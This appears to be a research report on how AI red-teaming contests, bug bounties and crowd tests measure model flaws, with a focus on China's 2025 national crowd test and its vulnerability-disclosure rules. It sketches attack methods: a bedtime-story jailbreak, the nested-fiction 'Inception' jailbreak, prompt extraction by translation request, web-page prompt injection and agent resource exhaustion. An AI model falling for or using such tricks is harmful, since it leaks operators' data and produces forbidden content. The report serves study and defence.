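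In practice, the tries are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker has 100 prompts, and one always works while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is again 1 percent, so the formula still gives a 63 percent chance of success in 100 tries. But someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1 percent chance, and someone who tries each prompt once is certain to succeed.

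Attackers also learn from refusals and change their approach, which tends to raise their chances of success. On a live service, the operator may notice them and close their accounts, which lowers those chances.

An average success rate can also hide a method that works far more often than the rest. Dongbi Data's *全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告* (2026), an assessment of 38 Chinese and foreign models, gives an overall attack success rate of 7.6 percent for direct requests and 53.8 percent for disguised scenarios combined with examples. Attackers can choose whichever method works best, so the highest rate for any known method usually indicates the danger better than the average across methods.

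### Human judges, model judges and answer keys

The organizer has to define success before anyone can count successful attacks, and a looser definition would produce more successes from the same answers. In one contest run by Gray Swan, a company that holds public red-teaming competitions, a model's answer to a request for harmful instructions counts only if it is complete and usable. Parody doesn't count, and the model has to supply most of the harmful content itself, so an entrant can't paste in the forbidden information and have the model repeat it.

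Human judges who know the subject are good at noticing when an answer sounds dangerous but is nonsense. They are also slow, get tired, and disagree with each other. Under the rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile phone industry's association, GSMA, three randomly assigned judges review each submission and two must approve it. If each judge were wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. The benefit shrinks if all three misunderstand the same rule or lack the same technical knowledge.

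Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every paper on jailbreaks and prompt injection reports a success rate assigned by an automated judge. A model judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may misclassify a refusal that discusses the topic as harmful, or miss harm in an unusual language or format. An entrant might also word an attack so that the judge misgrades the answer.

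Even a small error rate in judging can badly distort the result when few attacks succeed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed, and a model judge recognizes 90 of them but wrongly marks 5 percent of the failures as successes. Those 495 false successes bring the total to 585, so the measured success rate is almost 6 percent instead of 1 percent, and only about 15 percent of the attacks marked as successful actually succeeded. Organizers can limit the problem by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some attacks it marked as failures.

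A fixed answer key avoids disputes over interpretation. In a capture-the-flag contest, the entrant either has the hidden flag or does not. The national student contest of August 2026 also used a key, since the platform had a record of which data it had corrupted. The contest ranked the teams on each of the three tasks and added up their best scores.

Scoring with an answer key can still reward the wrong thing. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's guide to the student contest, the poisoning score is based on the share of corrupted items a team correctly identifies. The guide mentions no penalty for flagging clean items, and without one, a program that flagged everything might get full marks. The platform also corrupts a new random selection at each submission, so a team that submits often may get a lucky best score. A more basic limitation is that a key contains only the failures its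 author thought of, and one reason to invite outsiders is to find others.

### How prizes shape the findings

When every finding earns the same reward, entrants have a reason to look for easy ones. Someone who discovers a disguise that works can change the topic or a few details and submit it again. The GSMA challenge ranks participants by how many tasks they complete in 25-minute sessions, which encourages them to move on from difficult ones. The organizer gets many examples, which may be useful for training a filter, but they could all come from a few weaknesses.

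Paying more for severe flaws encourages researchers to look for rarer ones. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the price list of a bounty program run by Mozilla, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails, $2,500 for using its tools to escape the closed environment where it runs code, and $15,000 for extracting its parameters. But a researcher with a 2 percent chance of extracting the parameters can expect only $300 on average, less than a simple jailbreak pays, so the high price attracts mainly those who think they have a real chance. If researchers concentrate on severe flaws, the organizer may hear less about the common jailbreaks that ordinary users could stumble on.

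Prizes can also affect how well entrants document their work. Under its terms, 0DIN considers impact, timing and report quality when setting rewards (0DIN, 2026). Tencent pays up to 5,000 yuan extra for a clear report that helps its staff reproduce and fix a flaw.

The OpenClaw contest offers certificates instead of money, and winning teams must submit a paper, according to *DDL 2.0*, IJCAI's description of the workshop behind the contest. These terms probably appeal more to students and academics than to professional bounty hunters. The paper requirement may also produce better explanations of how the attacks work, but it gives researchers who want to keep a valuable technique secret a reason to stay away.

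### Disputed flaws: the OLMo exercise at DEF CON

These decisions proved difficult with real entrants at a public exercise in the United States. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacker conference, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), co-written by several of the judges, describes what worked and what went wrong.

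The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner in OLMo's safety program, UL Research Institutes. *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, AI Village's advice to entrants, defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Entrants therefore had to show that OLMo's behavior contradicted its documentation, in which the organizers had deliberately made claims that no model could meet. The judges asked whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the documentation.

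The judges began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports contained only one example of a known type of failure. The judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, because any language model will occasionally give a bad answer and a single one doesn't show how often the model fails.

Many of the hackers were used to security work, where one successful break-in is enough. One security engineer submitted a series of individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. Entrants could then mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for them.

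The engineer was frustrated again, but he went on to demonstrate more general failures. He earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early small payments and the later, stricter rule. They recommend rewarding single examples within limits. One person's experience is weak evidence for that, but the large number of jailbreaks is a clear case of entrants responding to payments.

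Other disputes were about whether an answer was harmful. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and some were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. Judges also had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. During the event, the organizers discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter too permissively. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the successful attacks might therefore have failed with a stricter setup.

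Another entrant, a policy researcher, found a flaw without a jailbreak. OLMo's documentation implied that the model was suitable for all common uses, and the researcher showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The Allen Institute quickly changed the documentation to exclude legal advice but left the model's behavior as it was, so a count of "resolved" flaws could include some that users can still encounter.

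Unlike an ordinary crowd test, the exercise used software that recorded every prompt and answer, so entrants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. McGregor and colleagues found the automated scoring tools "more confusing than useful". They most wished they had let entrants label each answer themselves, for example as safe or unsafe.

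Since 2024, some developers have paid for flaws that would not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety and abuse problems alongside its existing security program (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic offers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many forbidden requests, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). The OLMo judges similarly preferred systematic failures to single examples. In July 2025, however, the institute's comparison found that Google excluded jailbreaks from its program and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no comparable bounty.

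Contests have also moved from chatbots to agents. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan and other partners on a large competition to attack agents, which the center describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Agents make some disputes easier to settle, because a log can show whether the agent unlocked a door or sent a file. Judges still have to decide whether the user had authorized the action, which the log may not show.

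## The 2025 national crowd test and its 281 vulnerabilities

In September 2025, the organizers of China's first national crowd test of large models announced that white-hat hackers had found 281 vulnerabilities in 15 live products from 10 companies. Of these, 177 (63 percent) were specific to large models.

State bodies organized the test, but the roles of CNCERT and the CAC are unconfirmed. CNCERT probably ran it, since collecting vulnerability reports is its job. The testing dates and the rules for entrants are also unconfirmed.

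The usual figure is 559 testers, which is less certain than the totals for products and vulnerabilities. If it is right, there was about one vulnerability for every two testers. If the organizers also credited only the first person to report each flaw, as Tencent does, at least 278 testers received no credit. Some may have registered but never started, and others may have found only flaws that someone else had already reported.

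### The 15 products

The test covered base models, specialized models, agents and development platforms. A base-model product is a general chatbot. Developers adapt a specialized model to one field, such as medicine or law. Customers use a development platform to build their own chatbots and agents, usually by writing instructions, uploading documents and connecting tools.

The same weakness can have very different consequences across these products. An attacker who takes control of a plain chatbot may get it to write an insulting letter, but an agent with access to email could also send the letter. On a development platform, many customers share infrastructure, so one flaw might let a customer read another's documents.

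A flaw in shared software can also spread to everything built on it. Researchers at the Chinese security company 360 call this a "domino risk", according to 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026). The company's AI system for finding vulnerabilities examined the core of the OpenClaw agent and ten products derived from it, and confirmed 23 separate flaws, 12 of them high severity or worse. If one flaw in the core had passed to all ten derivatives, a tester could reasonably have counted it as one vulnerability or as eleven. The crowd test's organizers would have faced the same choice if any of the 15 products tested shared components.

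By August 2025, providers in China had filed 538 generative AI services and registered another 263 applications or functions, according to China Internet Network Information Center figures in 环球网's *5.15亿用户超九成选择国产大模型,中国AI产业迈入应用新阶段* (2025). The 15 products are equivalent to less than 3 percent of the filed services, but they probably accounted for a much larger share of actual use because they included chatbots from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba.

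The sample was not random, so scaling up the result would not reliably estimate the number of flaws in all 538 services. A small provider with no security staff might have many more flaws than Tencent, or it might have fewer because its product is very simple and offers little to attack.

### The five types of problem

The organizers described five types of problem: improper output, information leakage, prompt injection, weak protection against resource exhaustion, and traditional software flaws. They said prompt injection was the most common.

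**Improper output** is the result of a successful jailbreak, such as the novel's ending that a chatbot revealed in a bedtime story. It matters more when the forbidden material is harmful and many users are children. Xinhua's review of the 2026 Cybersecurity Week cites a survey covering 652 Chinese schools, in which 78.5 percent of the minors who used the internet had used AI for study, creative work or entertainment, and most could not reliably judge AI content.

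A developer can train the model on the bedtime-story request or add a filter for it, but neither fix guarantees that the model will refuse when someone asks for the same content as a stage play. The developer may close the report while much of the weakness remains.

**Information leakage** varies widely in severity. Suppose a travel agency's confidential instructions allow its chatbot to offer discounts of up to 20 percent. A customer asks the chatbot to translate all the text above the conversation into French, and the translation reveals the limit. The agency loses some bargaining power. If the chatbot could also see other customers' bookings, a similar request might reveal passport numbers. Each leak might count as one vulnerability in the total, though the second is far worse.

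Telling the chatbot never to mention the discount might not hold up against a new trick. It would be safer to keep the limit out of the chatbot's instructions and have an ordinary program approve or reject each price. For the bookings, the system should give the chatbot only the logged-in customer's records.

**Prompt injection** works because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents as one sequence of text, with no fully reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. A bookseller can therefore change what a chatbot recommends by hiding a sentence on a web page.

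Testers found this type most often partly because it is easy to look for. They can try it on any product that accepts text, without special tools, and can quickly reword a failed attempt. The problem also occurred outside China. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) publishes a newsletter on AI security news from around the world. Its issue for the same month, *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年 9月号* (2026), listed a series of cases of indirect prompt injection, the kind hidden in outside material, among its main topics.

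**Resource exhaustion** is a problem when a product doesn't adequately limit the work one user can make it do. Agents are especially exposed because they can break a task into further tasks. If a single message starts one task and every task creates two more, the tenth round contains 1,024 tasks. A tester doesn't have to let the process run that far, and may only need to show that the agent continues past a reasonable number of steps. The usual fixes are limits on time, length and spending, which are much easier to check than a change in a model's behavior.

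**Traditional software flaws** are kinds that also occur in software without AI. The 360 researchers found several kinds when they audited Flowise, a platform for building AI applications. Some let an attacker skip the login or exceed an account's permissions. In remote command execution, the attacker runs commands of their choice on the server. In path traversal, the attacker alters a file's address to reach a restricted folder.

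Configuration mistakes can be just as serious. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, a large study of publicly reachable language-model services, reports that insecure default settings often expose such services to the open internet. The study covers self-hosted models, so it is only indirect evidence about large Chinese companies' products. Still, the 104 vulnerabilities that were not specific to large models made up 37 percent of the crowd test's total, and experienced testers could have found many of them without knowing much about AI.

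#### How the types fit the totals

The five types can overlap because prompt injection is a method of attack, while improper output and information leakage are results. If a tester hides an instruction in a web page that makes the chatbot reveal a user's address, a judge could file the report under either prompt injection or information leakage. Such choices would affect which type ranked first.

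The known results don't include a count for each type, but the totals allow a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that the traditional flaws are exactly the 104 vulnerabilities not specific to large models, which leaves 177 for the other four types. If prompt injection was the most common of all five types, it must account for at least 105, leaving no more than 72 for improper output, information leakage and resource exhaustion together. If the organizers meant only that it was the most common of the four types specific to large models, it could account for as few as 45.

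Those two readings would lead to different priorities, because prompt injection would be the main problem by a wide margin with 105 or more cases but would barely exceed the other three with 45. The starting assumption may also be wrong, since the organizers could have counted some leaks or missing limits as ordinary software problems.

### Four products with fewer reported problems

The organizers named four well-known general-purpose products in which testers had found relatively few problems: Tencent's Hunyuan, Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan (known abroad as Ernie Bot), Alibaba's Tongyi, and Qingyan, from the AI developer Zhipu. The known results do not include the number of problems found in each, or the names of the products with the most problems.

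Naming only the better performers makes companies more likely to open their products to a national test, because a poor result will stay private. But it also makes the comparison hard to use. A customer can't tell whether Hunyuan had two vulnerabilities or 12, or whether a fifth product came close behind, so being one of the other 11 doesn't prove a bad result.

The number of flaws testers find depends on how many exist and what share the testers discover. Suppose chatbot A has 60 flaws and testers find a fifth of them, or 12, while chatbot B has 20 and testers find 90 percent, or 18. After both developers fix every reported flaw, A still has 48 and B has two, even though A looked safer because it had fewer reported flaws.

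The share of vulnerabilities that testers find could easily vary between products. Some products are free and quick to join, while others require a business account. An operator that blocks suspicious users may slow down testers without fixing any vulnerabilities. A simple chatbot has fewer functions than a development platform, so it may have fewer vulnerabilities even if its developer is less careful.

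There are reasons to take the four names seriously, though. Famous products probably attracted more testers than obscure ones, and a low count is better evidence of safety when more people have tested the product. Outsiders may also have found Tencent's easier software flaws through its permanent bounty program before the crowd test began, but that would not explain a low number of jailbreaks, because the program excludes improper text.

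#### Estimating what the testers missed

If organizers plant the flaws themselves, they can measure what share entrants find. The US government did this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. IPA reports that the finalists found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities, or 77 percent. They also found 18 unplanted flaws that were previously unknown, so even there the organizers had not known the total.

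Planting flaws in a chatbot that millions of people use would be reckless. The organizers of a crowd test could plant them in a private copy, or they could have two groups test the same product separately and compare their reports. Suppose the first group finds 30 flaws, the second finds 20, and ten appear on both lists. The second group has found ten of the first group's 30, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total:

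30 × 20 / 10 = 60

Together the groups have found 40 different flaws, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also requires judges to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Even so, it would use the duplicate reports that a crowd test usually discards, and it would give more information about a product's safety than the number of vulnerabilities alone.

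### What the average can and cannot show

The testers found 281 vulnerabilities across 15 products, an average of almost 19 per product, so these were more than a few isolated mistakes. A typical product may have had fewer than 19, because one product with many flaws would raise the average. If a single development platform had 150, for example, the other 14 products would average about nine.

The average of 19 flaws is also hard to interpret without knowing how long testers worked. Finding that many in an afternoon would be alarming, but it might be a respectable result if hundreds of people had worked full-time for several months. Participants' accounts could show how long they worked, which products they chose and which reports the judges rejected, but no detailed one has been found. It is also unclear whether everyone tested the same version of each product.

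The published crowd test results also don't include severity ratings. Zhipu, whose chatbot was among the four named products, gave slightly more detail when it later used its GLM-5.3 model to search for flaws in software. The company reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, about nine per project, and rated 1,097 of them (45 percent) as medium to high severity, according to SC Magazine UK's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*. The crowd test found about twice as many per product, but its targets, methods and definitions were all different, so the figures don't show that its products were less safe.

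The number may also depend on whether one counts vulnerabilities found, confirmed or repaired. The company 360 said that by June 2026 its AI system had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. The others may still be real, since many may have been awaiting review or never been sent to a regulator. In its audit of Flowise, the company counted 13 vulnerabilities, of which the project's developers had confirmed 12 and repaired five. All these figures come from promotional material that 财经网 published with a disclaimer. Testers found the crowd test's 281 vulnerabilities, but it is not clear how many the developers accepted.

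Even the 63 percent share for flaws specific to large models depends on how flaws are counted. If the judges had treated similar jailbreaks and injections as duplicates, and this had reduced the 177 to 89, the share would have fallen to 46 percent and ordinary software flaws would have been the majority. The safest conclusion is that both kinds of flaw were common.

That conclusion is useful to companies that sell protection against both. In November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, 360 published a white paper on large-model security and promoted its own products alongside it. According to 环球网's *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025), the head of 360's security business argued that traditional security companies don't understand AI well enough and that model developers lack experience of attack and defense. The mix of flaws in the crowd test fits his argument fairly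 well, but it isn't evidence that 360's products would have prevented them.

The organizers could have published a table of findings by product type, severity and repair status without revealing how to carry out any attack. Some contests have published much more. After a large public competition to attack AI agents, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) released a set of tests and the software for running them, so other researchers can measure new agents in the same way. Working attacks on live products are more sensitive, and withholding them was probably sensible, at least until the developers had fixed the products.

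### Repairs and the question of a second round

There is no published evidence that the organizers checked the repairs. Checking the repair of a traditional flaw can be as simple as repeating the attack on the new version. A prompt injection needs a broader check. If the developer blocks the bookseller's phrase "recommend this shop", the original attack will fail, but "send readers to this shop" may succeed. Testers would have to try new wordings and make sure that the chatbot could still summarize an honest web page containing the blocked phrase.

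A repair may not last, because developers often replace their models, and a new model can bring back a weakness that they had trained out of the old one. Attack methods also change quickly. For both reasons, Dongbi Data recommended continuous red-teaming and repeat tests in its 2026 assessment of language models, since a single test soon stops reflecting the real risk. The test found the 281 vulnerabilities in the 2025 versions of 15 products, and by late 2026 a developer could have replaced the model behind any of these products more than once.

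A second national round would show whether the same products had improved, especially if the organizers kept the rules and testing time similar, but none is confirmed for 2026. Xinhua (2026) reported that the organizers released AI test results titled 2026年人工智能技术赋能网络安全应用测试结果 at the opening of that year's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan on September 14. The title refers to AI technology that "empowers" cybersecurity, which suggests the test measured how well AI works as a security tool rather than how well AI products resist attack.

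## Where a reported vulnerability goes

Suppose a tester in a crowd test finds that anyone can read strangers' conversations in a chatbot app by changing a number in the web address. She reports the flaw to the organizer, whose judges confirm it and tell the developer. The developer may then have to inform the government, an agency may add the flaw to a national database, and the public may eventually read about it. The organizers of the 2025 crowd test have not published the route their findings took. If CNCERT ran the test, as seems likely, a state body knew about the flaws at least as early as the developers.

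The law is clearer about the later steps, at least for ordinary software. But the government wrote the rules in 2021, before chatbots were common, and how far they apply to jailbreaks is uncertain.

### The 2021 rules on network products

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Provisions on security vulnerabilities in network products (网络产品安全漏洞管理规定) on July 12, 2021, and they took effect that September. The legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among current law. The Provisions apply to hardware and software suppliers, network operators, platforms that collect vulnerability reports, and white-hat hackers, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*. The CAC coordinates supervision and MIIT does most of it, according to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration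 of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

Article 7 places the heaviest duties on the product's provider. A provider that discovers or learns of a flaw must verify it, assess the harm, and report it within two days to MIIT's vulnerability platform, the NVDB. The report must include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, dangers and scope. The NVDB then passes the information to CNCERT and to a national police notification center, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Providers must also patch the product and help users protect themselves, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021).

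If the chatbot's developer learned of the leak on a Monday and the two-day rule applied, three state bodies would have the details by about Wednesday. The Provisions require the repair to be "timely" but set no deadline in days, so the agencies could know about an unpatched flaw for weeks or months.

Network operators have a lighter duty. Article 8 requires them to verify and fix flaws in their own systems, but not to report them to MIIT. Most people use chatbots online without installing the model, so a chatbot developer could argue that it is a network operator and not a product supplier. That argument would be weaker for a phone app, and weaker still for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

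#### What researchers may publish or send abroad

The two-day deadline does not apply to independent researchers. Article 6 encourages them to tell the provider, and Article 10 encourages them to tell the state's vulnerability platforms too. In practice, the government may expect more from companies that work with it. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and the company told the American foundation that maintains it. In December, Reuters reported that MIIT had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry. Alibaba Cloud did not supply Log4j, so the deadline in Article 7 did not clearly apply to it.

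Article 9 restricts what anyone may publish. Among other things, a researcher may not:

- publish a flaw before the provider has released a fix, unless MIIT and the police ministry have assessed the case for doing so;
- publish details of flaws in networks or information systems that operators are using;
- publish or supply programs made specially for exploiting flaws;
- give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organization or individual other than the product's provider.

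Under the last rule, a Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Windows may report it to Microsoft but, until the flaw is public, may not share it with an American security company or present it at a foreign conference. Some early coverage omitted the exception for the product's maker. Information Security Buzz, for example, described a general ban on telling overseas organizations.

A similar omission in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* made the ban in Article 4 sound harsher than it is. The summary said Article 4 makes it illegal to collect, sell or publish information about vulnerabilities, but the translation in The Hacker News (2021) says that nobody may "illegally" do these things, which leaves room for legitimate bounty programs and crowd tests. Platforms that collect reports must register with MIIT, and under Article 5 they must keep a log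 of the reports they receive for at least six months, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* notes.

The ministry has continued to tighten its control over these platforms. On November 10, 2026, the NVDB and a first group of 18 platforms signed a self-discipline convention, according to 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The NVDB organized the drafting of the convention, whose 18 articles cover registration, user management, the events that platforms run, and how flaws are handled from collection to publication. Signatories include Butian (补天) and Vulbox (漏洞盒子), two established platforms where white-hat hackers submit findings.

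### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The Provisions do not define a vulnerability, so the question has no clear legal answer. The leaking chat app is easy to classify, because its server doesn't check who is requesting a conversation. A bedtime story that gets the same chatbot to reveal a novel's ending is much harder to classify, because the software may be working as its programmers intended.

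Chinese sources tend to define "vulnerability" broadly. The organizers of the crowd test counted improper output as a vulnerability, using the same word, 漏洞, that appears in the Provisions. The security company 360 also uses the word broadly in *大模型安全漏洞报告*, its report on large-model vulnerabilities. The section on the model itself covers data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial attacks, none of which requires a mistake in the code.

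But the duties in the Provisions suit software better than AI models. A provider has to name the affected version and supply a patch or an upgrade. The bedtime story may work on several versions and on competitors' models, and a developer can make it less likely to succeed without fixing the underlying weakness.

The same disagreement exists abroad. CVE, the main international catalog of software flaws, gives each flaw a number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts and poisoned training data do not meet the catalog's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA develops models as well as chips, so it has an interest in a narrow definition. The argument still has some merit, because a CVE number is most useful when a customer can look it up and install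 a fix.

In April 2025, CERT/CC, an American coordination center, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a formal vulnerability note of the kind it also issues for software flaws. In one of the jailbreaks, called "Inception", the attacker has the model imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene in which it has no safety rules. The method worked on several companies' services, which is probably why the center treated it as more than a bad answer from one chatbot.

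Prompt injection falls between the two cases because the program around the model mixes outside text with the developer's instructions. A widely used classification of software weaknesses has an entry for this, and GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities under it, including one that the software company GitLab fixed in October 2026. That is very few compared with the number of products built on language models, but the list shows that a prompt injection can get a catalog number when it affects a specific product and version.

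#### What would follow from each answer

If jailbreaks counted as vulnerabilities, a provider covered by Article 7 would have two days to report each one it learned about. People might find hundreds a week in a popular chatbot, many of them rewordings of the same trick, and MIIT would have to decide which were duplicates. Researchers could not publish a jailbreak until the developer had fixed it, which might never happen. They also could not show it to a foreign co-author unless it was already public.

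Chinese researchers publish on jailbreaks, including surveys by Li, Wu and colleagues and by Liang, He and colleagues. This suggests that the authorities don't apply the Provisions to general attack methods. It is weaker evidence about how they treat a prompt that works against a named product, because such a prompt is more like an ordinary exploit.

If jailbreaks did not count as vulnerabilities, the developer would still have duties under other rules. The CAC's 2023 interim measures for generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities. Findings from the same crowd test could therefore go to different regulators. The leaking server could go to MIIT as a security flaw, and a banned answer could go to the CAC as a content problem. It is unknown whether the 2025 organizers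 divided their findings this way.

### The AI vulnerability database and the alliance

Besides MIIT's platform, China has two older national vulnerability databases. CNCERT runs the CNVD. The China Information Security Evaluation Center runs the other, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), under the oversight of the Ministry of State Security, according to Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising*. That ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency.

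CNNVD has taken the lead on AI. On April 2, 2026, it issued a bulletin about a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, and the OpenClaw agent remained a concern (Trivium China, *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws*, 2026). In April it also started a national AI security vulnerability database (国家人工智能安全漏洞库, AIVD).

The new database relies on outside companies, which it calls technical support units. The list of the first group came out on September 22, 2026, at a vulnerability conference in Chongqing, according to Chongqing Daily (2026). The security company Venustech (2026), one of the units, says it submits and verifies vulnerabilities, regularly assesses AI flaws, and helps with emergency response. CNNVD also chose 360, citing its work finding and reporting AI vulnerabilities, according to 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026).

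Between these two announcements, CNNVD set up the AI security vulnerability governance alliance (人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟) during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. The alliance is meant to standardize how members discover, report, handle, disclose and share AI vulnerabilities. Members must promise to follow these procedures, and several said they would share vulnerability databases, hold joint attack-defense exercises and work on standards, according to ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态*. Venustech was a founding member of this alliance too, and ITBear's article mostly repeats the company's account.

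No standard, vulnerability list or exercise from the alliance has been confirmed. The AIVD's rules for accepting findings are also unclear. It may accept only flaws in AI software, which would exclude the bedtime-story jailbreak. If it also accepts jailbreaks, its staff will have the same trouble with duplicates as a contest's judges. The 2025 crowd test took place about seven months before the AIVD opened, so any findings from the test now in the database must have been added months afterward.

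The AIVD does not clearly replace the NVDB. The Provisions require reports to MIIT's platform, and there is no known equivalent duty to report to the AIVD. A developer in the alliance might therefore report the same flaw to MIIT, as the law requires, and to CNNVD, as it promised.

### Company reporting channels

Outside an event, someone who finds a flaw usually has to report it to the developer first. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study by Piao, Li and Woods for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 percent had no established policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks.

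The policies most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorization, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model. They most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (invented facts). Piao and colleagues classified 46 companies as actively clarifying their position on AI vulnerabilities, 115 as "silent" and 103 as "restrictive". They also compared the policies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles, and concluded that companies may address AI vulnerabilities only after these have appeared in research and real incidents.

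The study's published summary has no breakdown by country, so its percentages may not hold for Chinese companies, but the few Chinese examples fit the general pattern. Tencent pays for leaked chat records but doesn't accept reports of improper text, and in July 2025 DeepSeek had no bounty comparable to those of the large American developers. A white-hat hacker with a jailbreak for Tencent's chatbot would have had more reason to take it to a crowd test than to the company.

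Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, publishes a ledger of vulnerabilities it has found in other people's software. The ledger contains 2,436 entries, and Zhipu rates 1,097 of them as critical or high, which is more serious than the "medium to high" in SC Magazine UK's account. Zhipu has made only 53 entries public, but keeping the rest private is normal while maintainers work on repairs. The ledger is a useful record of what happens to software flaws that a Chinese AI company finds, but it contains no evidence about jailbreaks of Zhipu's own chatbot.

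### The Tianfu Cup and the dispute over intelligence use

Some foreign analysts argue that this system supplies Chinese intelligence with ways to break into computers, because agencies can learn of flaws before patches are released. If an agency learns of a Windows flaw two days after its discovery and Microsoft releases a patch on day 90, the agency could use the flaw for 88 days against people who cannot yet fix it. Many of them would remain exposed for longer because they install updates late.

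The best-known case comes from the Tianfu Cup, an exploit competition that Chinese companies started in 2018 after the government discouraged their teams from competing abroad. At the first contest, a researcher from 360 won $200,000 for an attack that took control of an iPhone through a web page. Apple fixed the flaws about two months later. In 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that the US government had concluded that Chinese intelligence used the same attack against Uyghurs before the fix. This is fairly strong evidence that one contest finding reached state hackers, but the case predates the 2021 rules, and the evidence does not show who passed the attack on.

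The contest returned in 2026, and 360 won it. The company says its AI system helped find about half of the flaws it identified there. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that 360 also claims the system has found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities in total, more than 50 of them high-severity flaws in products such as Windows, Android and OpenClaw. At least one claim is doubtful, because Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with a Windows flaw that 360 says it found.

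Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thinks the legal setting may matter more than how good 360's AI is. He told Bloomberg that because companies have close ties to the state, better vulnerability discovery "can translate more directly into offensive use" (Insurance Journal, *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*).

His description of the law is a little too broad. The Provisions impose the two-day duty only on providers, whereas he and others say that researchers must disclose what they find. The 2018 notice on competitions is closer to his description, because it requires anyone who finds a serious flaw at a contest to report it. Providers' mandatory reports go to MIIT's platform, the police center and CNCERT, not to the Ministry of State Security.

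But that ministry has more direct sources. It oversees CNNVD, one of the four state platforms that Article 10 names for voluntary reports. The Tianfu Cup's winner, 360, is one of the companies that submit vulnerabilities to CNNVD's AI database. Five of the six most recent entries in Zhipu's ledger, for software such as Linux and Apple's Safari, have CNNVD numbers as well as CVE numbers. These numbers are weak evidence of an intelligence advantage, since CNNVD also catalogs flaws that are already public. Stronger evidence would be that CNNVD received the details before the flaws were patched.

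Chinese officials describe the system as a way to protect users. According to 第一财经, the stated purpose of the November 2026 convention was to create orderly and lively channels for reporting vulnerabilities and to improve repairs across the industry. The same month, 环球网's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (2026) presented 360's AI system as a contribution to "global vulnerability governance". The foreign ministry regularly says that China opposes all cyberattacks. These statements do not address the charge that intelligence officers see flaws early, and no direct official reply is known.

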